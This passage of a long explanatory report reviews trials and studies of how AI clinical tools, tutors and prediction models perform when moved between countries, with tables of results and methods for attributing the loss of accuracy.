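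Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

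The notes improved again, and the Kenyan physicians judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. But the tool did not measurably improve the use of antibiotics for fever or the treatment of high blood pressure. A co-author, Alastair Denniston, suggests in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that better decisions may change few outcomes because many people who visit a primary care clinic recover without much treatment. The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures, but not a small benefit or a rare harm.

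Penda is also an unusual place to test such a tool because it is a private, urban network with good electronic records and regular quality checks. A rural public clinic might benefit more because its care has more room to improve, or less because it lacks the staff and equipment to act on the advice.

### A second examination in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, judged a language model's advice without relying only on notes. They worked at two private clinics in Kano with 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often run rural clinics without a doctor. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a treatment plan, received the model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Patients received only the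 physician's treatment.

After seeing the model's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of 660 patients, and they said that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point. Fewer plans omitted a necessary medicine, but more included a useless test.

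Laboratory results were similar. After seeing the model's comments, workers ordered fewer malaria tests for people who did not have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not find significantly more of the ill patients. About 11% of the patients tested for anaemia had it, and the workers' plans missed nearly all of them both before and after the advice. The physicians missed about as many, so their judgement was an imperfect standard.

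The researchers also asked academic doctors from Kano to review the written plans for 59 patients. The researchers chose patients for whom the physicians had seen serious errors or a large difference between the two plans, so the figures from this review don't represent the whole study.

| | Academic doctors reading the notes | Physicians who had examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
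| Change after the model's advice | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Original plans that risked long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after the model's advice | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

Both changes in the physicians' column could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement was over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the academic doctors saw more benefit than the physicians did in the extra treatment the model suggested. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians, who had met the patients, may have had a better idea of who would keep taking the medicine.

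The Kenyan results also showed large improvements in notes and little change in patients. But comparing the two countries can't show that language models work better in Kenya than in Nigeria, because the health workers had different training, the tools gave advice in different ways, and the researchers measured different things.

Incomplete notes don't explain most of the problem either. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physician's. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that would bring their plans closer to the physician's.

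Training a model on local material may help, but the evidence so far comes mostly from tests using written questions. HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, adapted a small Meta model to answer questions about pregnancy and childbirth. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Nigerian physicians rated the adapted model's answers 4.9% higher than the original's. The researchers work for HelpMum and did not test the effect on patients.

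The evidence from South Asia is at an earlier stage. A Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, used written cases rather than patients, giving each of 60 physicians up to six. In India, a trial with 672 planned participants is comparing doctors with nurses who use a language model. It was still recruiting in February 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning*.

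### Two trials of AI tutors

Two school trials found gains of very different sizes. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 maths classrooms. Researchers from Google and the education organisation Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a Gemini feature meant to help students work through a problem. Google asked teachers to use the tutor in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and 69% of students used it. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The published significance level implies a range of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be very small or very large.

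*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year randomised trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used the Khan Academy learning site with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial maths sessions. The paper reports gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Students seldom used the tutor, and when they did, they rarely discussed the mathematics with it.

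| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Junior secondary | Middle school, in remedial sessions |
| Tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khanmigo, within Khan Academy |
| Measure | Maths scores | Maths scores |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| New position of a student at the 50th percentile | 60th | about 53rd |

The last row assumes that scores follow a bell curve. It makes the effects easier to picture but not easier to compare, because a standard deviation depends on how much the students in each trial differ from one another. Google equates the gain in Sierra Leone with more than a year of typical progress there, but the same gain could be less than a year's progress in a school system where students normally learn faster.

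These results don't show that AI tutors work better in Sierra Leone than in the United States, because the two trials used different products and the students in Tennessee were in remedial sessions. Teachers in Sierra Leone made the tutor part of their lessons, while students in Tennessee could largely ignore it. The resources students had without the tutor also differed, and a tutor may add more where teachers and textbooks are scarce than where students already have good software.

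A comparison between two countries can be unfair even when both use the same product. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied Khan Academy at 83 government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. All the schools had access to the site, and the researchers tested whether more support in using it improved learning. The reported gains therefore measure the effect of the extra support, not of Khan Academy or an AI tutor. To measure the effect of the country, researchers would need to compare similar students in both countries, using the same tutor, support and test, and randomly assign some students in each country to go without the tutor.

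## How much is lost when one model is tested in many countries

Many of the cases above became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how much accuracy a model usually loses abroad. Some researchers have measured this by testing models in many countries at once. The average loss in these studies was often moderate, but the loss in individual countries ranged from none to almost all of what the model had learned.

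### Leave-one-country-out testing

If researchers pool records from several countries and split them at random, the model is trained on records from every country in the test. Leave-one-country-out testing avoids this. *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (2026) describes training a model on 43 of 44 countries, testing it on the remaining one, recording the AUC, and repeating until every country has been left out once. The result estimates how well the model would work in a country with no training data.

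The same method can look much better when tested on a random split of the data than on a country left out of training. In Adjei's maize-yield study, the share of variance explained was 22 to 38 percentage points higher with random splits than with leave-one-country-out tests. Adjei wants leave-one-country-out testing to be the default for any yield model meant for use across borders.

Measuring a loss also requires a baseline. One option is the model's score in its original country, but cases in the new country may be harder to predict. Another is the score of a model trained on local data, which accounts for that difficulty. However, if the local model had little data to learn from, the imported one will look better than it is.

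### An American model of student achievement in 65 countries

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, used data from the 2015 round of PISA, an international survey in which students take a standard test and answer questions about their home, school and attitudes. They trained a model on 4,572 American students to predict which students were in the top tenth of their country in science, then tested it on 459,842 students in 65 countries.

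The performance measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that placed nobody in the top tenth would classify 90% of students correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

The American model scored 71.6% in the United States and 60.2% on average across the 65 countries. On average, its advantage over guessing was a little less than half what it was in the United States. The best result was 74% in Sweden and the worst was 50% in Indonesia.

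Accuracy rose with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, health and education, and the correlation was strong (0.86). Models trained on each country's own data did equally well at every level of development, so students in less developed countries were not harder to predict. The predictors had different effects in different countries, which is a relationship shift. Ambition and enjoyment of science went with high scores in the United States but mattered less in poorer countries, where eating dinner after school mattered more.

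When students left questions unanswered, Li and colleagues filled each gap with the American median. If an Indonesian student skipped the question about books at home, for example, the model received the typical American answer. The researchers chose this method to imitate a developer who knows nothing about the new country, and they acknowledge that many countries' answers differ from American ones. The measured loss therefore combines the effect of using the model in another country with the effect of filling in American answers.

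The researchers also trained models to find the top half and the bottom tenth of students, and the results suggest that some of the loss came from the threshold.

| Correlation with the Human Development Index | Finding the top half | Finding the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | −0.51 |
| Specificity | −0.79 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In less developed countries, the models tended to put too few students in the top half and too many in the bottom tenth. A model trained on data from American homes might predict low achievement for a student with few books at home, even in a country where most homes have few books. A local threshold would correct that kind of error but could not recover the whole loss, because the AUC was also lower in these countries.

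For the bottom tenth, the two kinds of error partly cancelled out because the model caught more of the weakest students in less developed countries but also wrongly flagged more of the others. The index explains about 74% of the variation between countries in balanced accuracy for the top tenth (0.86²), but only about 8% for the bottom tenth (0.28²). Li and colleagues describe their main result as robust to the choice of task. Its direction does hold across tasks, but the relationship is much weaker for the bottom tenth, the group a ministry looking for struggling students would care about most.

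### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood, in 68,856 children under five. Their data came from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which use standard questionnaires in many countries. The predictors included the child's age and growth, the mother's education, household wealth and altitude.

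For each country, the researchers compared models trained on data from local children with models trained on data from the other 15 countries. They used four kinds of model. The table shows AUCs for logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, and TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables of data.

| Test country | Logistic regression, local | Logistic regression, other 15 countries | TabPFN, local | TabPFN, other 15 countries |
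|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 0.721 | 0.634 | 0.757 | 0.650 |
| Bolivia | 0.677 | 0.495 | 0.712 | 0.638 |
| Ghana | 0.674 | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.593 |
| Guatemala | 0.712 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.690 |
| Jordan | 0.676 | 0.613 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Liberia | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.664 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 0.630 |

The average loss was 0.03 for logistic regression and 0.06 for TabPFN. TabPFN was the better model when trained on local data but had no advantage when trained only on foreign data. A larger foreign dataset did not make up for the lack of local data. The local Armenian models were trained on data from about 1,050 children, and the imported ones on data from more than 67,000.

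Brima and colleagues conclude that the test country mattered more than the kind of model, and that the models rarely differed by more than 0.03 to 0.04 when tested on a new country. But their results include some large exceptions. In Ghana, logistic regression lost almost nothing, while TabPFN lost 0.087. In Bolivia, logistic regression did no better than guessing, while a third kind of model, LightGBM, scored 0.658, almost the same as with local data. So a buyer can't assume that two products with similar scores at home will lose the same amount abroad.

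Missing answers may also have contributed to the losses. More than half of the records had at least one gap, which the researchers filled with typical values from the training countries. Every record from Armenia, Bolivia and Jordan had a gap, and logistic regression had its three largest losses there. This could be a coincidence, since the three countries differ from the rest in other ways.

The researchers then trained models on one country at a time and tested each on the other 15, which gave 240 ordered pairs of countries. Most AUCs were between 0.55 and 0.72. The lowest were about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

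A model that worked well when moved from one country to another did not always have a counterpart that worked well in the opposite direction. Models trained in Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti or Bolivia did comparatively well elsewhere, while models trained in Armenia or Jordan mostly did badly. Armenia was also where local models scored highest, so a high score at home does not mean a model will work well in other countries.

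Brima and colleagues suggest that the variety of causes explains the asymmetry. A model trained where anaemia comes from poor diet, infection and poverty can learn the signs of all three. It may then work in a country where only diet matters, but a model trained in that country would not have learned the signs of infection. They did not test this explanation. Armenia also had the smallest sample, which would weaken any model trained there, but Jordan's sample was larger than Ghana's.

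### An average loss close to zero in South Asia

A small average loss can hide a large one. *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia* (Mullick, Nourin and colleagues, 2026) used the same family of surveys to study 796,374 women in five countries. Its model predicted which women the surveyors had selected for questions about domestic violence, not which women had experienced it.

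| Test country | Women | AUC, trained locally | AUC, trained on the other four countries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 29,461 | 0.871 | 0.872 | +0.001 |
| India | 724,115 | 0.920 | 0.837 | −0.082 |
| Myanmar | 12,885 | 0.643 | 0.667 | +0.024 |
| Nepal | 14,845 | 0.633 | 0.648 | +0.015 |
| Pakistan | 15,068 | 0.610 | 0.622 | +0.012 |

The average loss across the countries was 0.006, because small gains in four countries almost cancelled out the drop in India. The average loss is about 0.074 if each woman counts equally instead of each country, because 91% of the women were Indian.

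The task also made transfer unusually easy. Surveyors generally choose one eligible woman per household, so a woman's chance of selection depends heavily on how many eligible women live with her, whichever country she is in. In all five countries, a local model that used only such facts about the household ranked women slightly better than the imported model, which used more information.

The drop in India may come partly from differences in how countries recorded the data. Surveyors interviewed only 15% of the Indian women recorded as selected, compared with at least 96% in the other countries, so the code for "selected" may have meant something different in India. Mullick and colleagues treat the code as having the same meaning in every country.

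### Endoscopy images in Nepal and prostate slides in Iraq

Two recent medical tests had very different results. In *SAGE*, Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of neural network to label what is visible in images from a camera inside the gut. They used public image collections from Scandinavia for training, then tested the networks on 1,300 images from 290 patients at Dhulikhel Hospital in Nepal. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

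| Training images | Network | Test images from the same collection | Nepalese images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir (Norway) | ResNet-50 | 87.1 | 11.6 |
| HyperKvasir (Norway) | DenseNet-121 | 83.8 | 16.9 |
| GastroVision (Norway and Sweden) | ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 12.7 |
| GastroVision (Norway and Sweden) | DenseNet-121 | 56.5 | 24.3 |

Differences in labelling may account for some of the average 55-point drop. The collections used different labels, so Oli and colleagues had to match the European labels to the Nepalese ones, relying partly on experts' judgement. If doctors in the two regions apply a label such as "inflammation" differently, a model can recognise what it learned in Norway and still be marked wrong. The European models also chose only one label per image, while a Nepalese image could have several. The researchers did not measure how much these differences contributed. Asking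 the Nepalese experts to label a sample of the European images would have helped them do so.

The Nepalese images are also hard to label. Three experts who labelled 100 of them agreed only moderately on which part of the gut was visible, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Networks trained only on the Nepalese images also did poorly, with an average precision of 0.18 and 0.30 across labels, where 1 is perfect. Both scores rose to about 0.40 when the networks were trained on the Norwegian images first and then fine-tuned on the Nepalese ones. Much of what the networks learned from the Norwegian images was therefore useful in Nepal, although models trained only on those images were not useful there.

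Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, tested three models that look for cancer in prostate tissue and grade how aggressive it appears. They had trained all three for this task on 51,247 slides from Sweden and Norway, and tested them without adjustment on 339 slides from 185 patients at a hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq.

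| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Range across ten European sites | 90–100% | 87–97% |
| Iraq, model designed for prostate tissue | 97.1% | 94.5% |
| Iraq, model based on Virchow2 | 98.9% | 88.4% |
| Iraq, model based on UNI | 98.3% | 85.4% |

Virchow2 and UNI are general-purpose networks for tissue images. Only the UNI model's specificity fell outside the European range, and by less than the margin of error. On 59 slides that three pathologists had graded independently, the models agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another.

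The test conditions, however, were better than those in routine use. The stain on older slides had faded, so the team cut new ones from the stored tissue and shipped them to Sweden, where staff scanned them and rescanned any that were out of focus. The study shows that the models can grade tissue from Iraqi patients, but not that they would work on slides routinely prepared and scanned in Erbil. The models gave nearly the same grades on images from a cheap, compact scanner, which removes one obstacle to using them there.

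### Adapting a British model in Vietnam

None of these tests shows what a hospital should do when an imported model fails. Yang and colleagues, whose British covid model ranked Vietnamese patients barely better than chance, compared using that model unchanged, fine-tuning it on Vietnamese patients, and training a new model on Vietnamese patients alone. The fine-tuned and new models appear to have been trained on about 730 patients in Ho Chi Minh City or 640 in Hanoi. All AUCs below are for neural networks using the measurements recorded in both countries.

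| Model | Tested in Ho Chi Minh City | Tested in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| New, trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| New, trained in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| British, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| British, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |

Fine-tuning the British model on local data and training a new model from scratch on local data both worked much better than using the British model unchanged. Fine-tuning clearly beat training from scratch in Ho Chi Minh City, but in Hanoi the difference could be due to chance. A model from the other Vietnamese hospital also did better than the unchanged British one, though not as well as a model trained on site.

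No version tested in Vietnam matched the AUCs of roughly 0.76 to 0.82 that the model achieved in Britain. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at infectious-disease hospitals, and covid is harder to distinguish from bacterial pneumonia than from an injury. The AUC fell by about 0.21 between Britain and Ho Chi Minh City. Local training recovered 0.09 of that drop, and fine-tuning instead recovered 0.13. At least part of the remaining gap probably reflects harder cases, which adapting the model would not change.

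Even after fine-tuning, the model wasn't ready for use, because it still flagged about six in ten uninfected patients at both hospitals. In earlier work within Britain, the researchers had tried changing only the threshold, which helped less than fine-tuning. A new threshold could have done little in Hanoi, where the unchanged model ranked patients almost at random.

Yang and colleagues also filled in measurements the Vietnamese hospitals had not recorded, using values from similar British patients. This raised the unchanged model's AUC in Ho Chi Minh City only from 0.577 to 0.590. Some of the recorded values were doubtful. One patient's haemoglobin was listed as 11 grams per litre, a level barely compatible with life. The correct value may have been 11 grams per decilitre, which is normal or slightly low.

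### The size of the losses

Three of the studies report AUCs for both imported and locally trained models, which allows a rough comparison on one scale. The share of a local model's advantage over guessing that an imported model keeps is

share kept = (imported AUC − 0.5) ÷ (local AUC − 0.5).

| Task and test country | Local AUC | Imported AUC | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey selection, Myanmar | 0.643 | 0.667 | 117% |
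| Anaemia (TabPFN), Rwanda | 0.670 | 0.649 | 88% |
| Survey selection, India | 0.920 | 0.837 | 80% |
| Anaemia (TabPFN), average of 16 countries | 0.685 | 0.630 | 70% |
| Anaemia (TabPFN), Ghana | 0.680 | 0.593 | 52% |
| Covid, Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.577 | 47% |
| Covid, Hanoi | 0.662 | 0.515 | 9% |

The anaemia results are consistent with a typical loss of about a third, but that figure would poorly predict the loss in any one country. Losses vary almost as much within a single study as between studies, and the phone-based wealth models described earlier lost more than most of the others. The imported anaemia and survey models also had an advantage over many commercial products because they were trained on data from several countries.

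### Income and distance as predictors of loss

The student study is the best evidence that a country's level of development predicts the loss. For finding the top half of students, accuracy correlated more strongly with the full development index (0.74) than with income per person alone (0.57). The study used only an American model, so it can't show whether models work badly in less developed countries or in countries that differ from the one where they were trained. Testing an Indonesian model in Vietnam and the United States would help separate these explanations.

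The anaemia results slightly favour the second explanation. Most of the training countries were poor, and TabPFN's largest loss was in Armenia, which is richer than most of them. But Gabon and Guatemala are also among the richer countries in the study, and its losses there were below average.

Distance between countries doesn't reliably predict the loss either. Losses grew with distance in one of the crop-mapping studies, and the American student model did well in Sweden and badly in Indonesia. But the Scandinavian prostate models worked in Iraq, and the Dutch kidney model lost much of its accuracy in neighbouring Germany. Similar patients, equipment and labels probably matter more than distance, although none of these studies measured all three.

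### How publication may distort the picture

The suspected bias towards publishing favourable outside tests may be stronger when researchers have a commercial interest. Two of the Iraqi study's researchers own shares in the company Clinsight. This does not make the study's result wrong. The team followed a plan registered in advance and is releasing the slides for others to check.

Researchers can also have the opposite incentive, to find a large drop in performance. Oli and colleagues were introducing a new collection of Nepalese images, which would have seemed less necessary if European models had worked well in Nepal.

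Studies that test every country in an existing survey are less prone to both problems, because the researchers can't easily leave out countries with inconvenient results. But their averages still omit countries without survey data, and those countries are the most likely to depend on an imported model.

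## Finding out which difference caused the loss

The systems described so far failed in different ways. The table lists what differed between the settings, what failed, whether a test on stored local data would have revealed the problem, and what helped. "Ranking" means a system became worse at telling people or cases apart, and "answer" means its output was wrong or unsuited to the place.

| Case | What differed | What failed | Would stored local data have shown it? | What helped |
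|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening in Thailand | Lighting, clinic routines, internet speed, distance to specialists | Image capture and follow-up | Partly: the archive showed rejected photographs but not delays | Specialists' review of rejected photographs |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, Vietnam to South Africa | Patients, sputum tests | Threshold | Yes, with sputum results | A new threshold |
| African credit scorecard in Peru | Business size, meaning of some answers | Ranking, probably | Partly: lenders lack repayment records for people they refused | Local repayment data, for some applicants |
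| Phone-based wealth estimates, Rwanda and Afghanistan | Calling customs, who owned a phone | Ranking | Yes, with a local survey | Local training data |
| Crop diagnosis from leaf photographs | Backgrounds, crops, diseases | Answer | Yes, with field photographs | Training on field photographs |
| ChatGPT's rice advice in Kano | Planting dates, seed rates | Answer | Yes, with local experts' answers | Not tested in Kano; local facts helped in Bihar |
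| Speech recognition | Accent, language, noise | Answer | Yes, with recordings of ordinary speech | Local recordings, for most languages |
| Watson for Oncology in Asia | Guidelines, drug costs | Answer | Partly: it showed disagreement, not who was right | No remedy tested |
| Language-model advice in Nigerian clinics | Real patients instead of written cases | Answer, and health workers' use of it | No: someone had to examine the patients again | Fuller notes, slightly |
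| British covid model in Vietnam | Patients, prevalence, recorded measurements | Ranking | Yes | Fine-tuning on local patients |
| American student model in 65 countries | What predicts achievement | Ranking and threshold | Yes | Local training data |
| Scandinavian endoscopy models in Nepal | Images, labels | Answer | Yes | Fine-tuning on local images |
| Scandinavian prostate models in Iraq | Patients, slides | Almost nothing | Yes: the test used stored tissue | Freshly cut slides, scanned in Sweden |

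Testing on stored data would have revealed most of the failures in ranking, thresholds and answers, but would have missed much of the trouble in Thailand and Nigeria, which arose in the clinics' daily work.

Local data helped in most cases, but the amount needed varied widely. A few hundred stored X-rays were enough to choose a threshold for detecting tuberculosis, while fixing models that ranked people poorly required data from hundreds or thousands of local people with known outcomes.

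A remedy can work without showing which difference caused the loss. Vietnamese covid patients differed from British ones in several ways at once, and fine-tuning adjusts for all of them together. Knowing the cause matters when a cheap fix, such as a new threshold or one extra question on a form, might work as well as an expensive one.

### Splitting a loss into parts

Suppose a screening system catches 95% of ill people who have symptoms and 60% of those who don't. In the original country, 80% of the ill people tested had symptoms, so overall sensitivity was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. In the new country, only 30% have symptoms. If nothing else changed, sensitivity there would be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%.

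Sensitivity in a local test is 62%, a loss of 26 points. The different mix of patients explains 17.5 of those points. The remaining 8.5 could come from a changed relationship between image and disease, a different camera, or a different way of confirming who is ill. They could also be due to chance, because with only 100 ill people in the test, sensitivity could fall almost 9 points below its expected value.

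The split also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose that in the local test the system now catches 90% of ill people with symptoms and 50% of those without, which gives the observed 62%. The new rates would give 82% with the original mix of patients. In this order, the changed rates explain 6 points of the loss and the changed mix explains 20. Both calculations are correct, and the mix accounts for most of the loss in both.

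Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the first version of the split as

change in average error = [E₁(Z₀) − E₀(Z₀)] + E₁(Z₁ − Z₀).

The subscript 0 marks the original setting and 1 the new one. Z₀ and Z₁ are the error rates for people with given characteristics in each setting, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the people in that setting. The bracketed term is the part of the loss due to the changed mix of people, 17.5 points in the example, and the last term is the remaining 8.5 points.

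This calculation fails if the new country has kinds of people missing from the original data, because nobody knows the old error rate for them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* proposes DISDE, a method that compares error rates only on the kinds of people found in both settings. An analyst trains a second model to predict which setting each record came from, then gives the most weight to records whose setting that model cannot predict. The weight on people with inputs x is proportional to p(x)q(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)], where p(x) and q(x) measure how common such people are in the original and new settings.

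DISDE divides the loss into three parts, each of which suggests a different remedy. The paper illustrates them with models that predict whether someone has a job.

| Source of the loss | Example | Remedy | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases that the model has seen are more common | Training data with too many people aged 25 or under | Giving older people in the existing data more weight | 69% to 80% |
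| The same inputs go with different outcomes | A West Virginia model without education data, used in Maryland | Adding education as an input | 61% to 70% |
| The new setting has people rarely or never seen in training | Training data with nobody over 25 | Collecting data on all ages | 66% to 73% |

The remedy for Maryland was to add people's education to the West Virginia data, which required no new training data from Maryland. But the researchers had created each problem themselves, so they knew what to look for. In practice, DISDE can show that the relationship changed, but someone with local knowledge has to suggest a reason, such as education. The method also needs known outcomes from the new setting and reasonable overlap between the two populations.

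A small drop in a model's average accuracy can hide a large drop for some group of patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. Their method, SHIFT, tests whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any group above a chosen size. If it has, SHIFT tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the drop.

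Unlike many earlier methods, SHIFT does not require a full diagram of how the variables cause one another, but it considers only certain kinds of change. It lists a variable as a possible explanation whenever the data don't rule it out, so a small local sample may leave many candidates for an expert to sort through.

All these methods use local outcomes, which can take months to collect. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) tries to estimate the loss from local inputs alone. Any such estimate needs an assumption about what stayed the same. If identical loan applications started to lead to more defaults, for instance, a lender couldn't detect the change from the applications alone.

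### What a different mix of patients can explain

A simpler check is whether the model's ranking or its calibration changed. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), van Amsterdam argues that a change in case-mix affects the two differently depending on whether the model diagnoses a present condition or predicts a future one.

Diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers tuberculosis from a shadow on the lung. If a new clinic differs only in having a larger share of patients with tuberculosis, X-rays of people with and without the disease look the same as before. The model's AUC, sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same, but its calibration changes. Forecasting usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. If the new clinic differs only in having older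 patients, the risk at any given age and cholesterol level is unchanged. A well-calibrated model therefore stays calibrated, but its AUC can rise or fall.

This helps interpret some of the earlier cases. Different prevalence alone could not explain why the tuberculosis products missed a larger share of cases in South Africa at the Vietnamese thresholds, so either the images of ill people differed or the two studies counted different people as ill. The Dutch kidney model forecasts an outcome, and its lower AUC in Germany and France could come entirely from a different mix of children. EuroSCORE also forecasts an outcome, so its worsening calibration points more to a change in how risk factors relate to death, for example because surgery became safer, than to a changed mix of patients.

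The rule holds only if the mix is all that changed. Van Amsterdam checked it against 1,170 outside tests of 342 heart-disease models and found that AUCs varied more for forecasting models than for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of those tests involved diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak support for the rule.

By the same argument, van Amsterdam reads a test in which neither measure changes as a sign that the two settings were not very different, rather than as proof that the model is robust.

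### When a result can be carried over

Reweighting the old results to fit a new population works only if certain things are the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, give a formal way to decide whether enough is the same, a problem they call transportability. Their theory concerns the effects of interventions measured in experiments, but the reasoning also applies to a model's accuracy.

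The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then adds a marker, S, pointing to every variable that may behave differently in the two populations. By leaving S off a variable, the analyst is claiming that it depends on its causes in the same way in both populations.

Suppose a trial in one country measures how many patients attend a specialist after a clinic introduces AI eye screening. Attendance depends on how far patients live from the hospital, and distances are longer in a second country. S therefore points to distance but not to attendance. The result for the second country is

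P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z.

- x is the use of AI screening, and do(x) means that the researchers imposed it instead of observing clinics that had chosen it
- y is attendance at the specialist
- z is the patient's distance group, near or far
- P is a probability in the trial country, and P\* is a probability in the new one

Suppose 80% of patients who live nearby attend, compared with 40% of those who live far away. If three-quarters of patients in the trial country live nearby, attendance there is 70%. At the same rates, predicted attendance in a country where only a quarter live nearby is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. This prediction requires data on how far patients in the new country have to travel, but it doesn't require a new trial.

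Reweighting can also be a mistake. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a case in which the study recorded a proxy for age but not age itself. Suppose younger patients attend more often, and the trial recorded smartphone ownership instead of age. If the second country's patients are the same ages but more of them own smartphones because phones are cheaper there, reweighting by ownership would treat them as younger, even though the original result should carry over unchanged.

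The formula also changes if the populations differ in a step between the intervention and the outcome. For example, AI screening might shorten the wait for a result by different amounts in the two countries. The analyst would then replace P\*(z) with P\*(z | x), where z is now the waiting time, and estimate it from local records of clinics that already have the software. This assumes that nothing else about those clinics affects the wait.

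Sometimes no formula exists. If specialists in the second country charge a fee, patients who live the same distance away may attend less often, so S has to point to attendance itself. If nobody has recorded how the fee affects attendance, the trial can't determine the answer, however large it was, and someone has to collect local attendance data. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a correct formula whenever the diagram allows one.

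The 70.5% sensitivity estimate in the earlier example was calculated this way. It assumed an arrow from S to symptoms but none from S to the system's success with each group, and the observed sensitivity of 62% suggests that this assumption was wrong. The missed-call custom would create the same problem for phone-based wealth models.

The weak point is the diagram, which people draw from what they know about the two places. If they overlook a difference, the formula still produces a precise answer, but it may be wrong.

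### Separating the camera from the country

Another approach is to change one thing at a time. *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* attempts this with a model that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. Its developers had trained it on photographs from two types of specialist or professional camera. The researchers tested it on photographs taken with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand, then retrained it with phone photographs from all of these countries except Bolivia.

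| Training photographs | Test photographs | AUC, normal against the rest | AUC, precancer or cancer against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cameras | Original cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Original cameras | Phone, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Original cameras, plus phone in five countries | Phone, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The original model classified none of the phone photographs as normal. After training on phone photographs from elsewhere, it identified precancer in Bolivia nearly as well as it had with the original cameras. The researchers conclude that the camera matters more than the country. A plot of the model's internal measurements supports this conclusion, because the photographs clustered by camera and phone photographs from different countries overlapped.

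These tests don't fully separate the camera's effect from the country's, because the move to the phone also changed the countries. The researchers tested the original model on all six countries but the retrained one only on Bolivia. With the retrained model, the AUC for identifying normal photographs recovered only 0.05 of the 0.23 it had lost. Clinics also selected women differently. In Bolivia, they photographed women who had tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, while every Brazilian participant had a confirmed high-grade lesion. Photographing the same women with both cameras would isolate the camera's effect.

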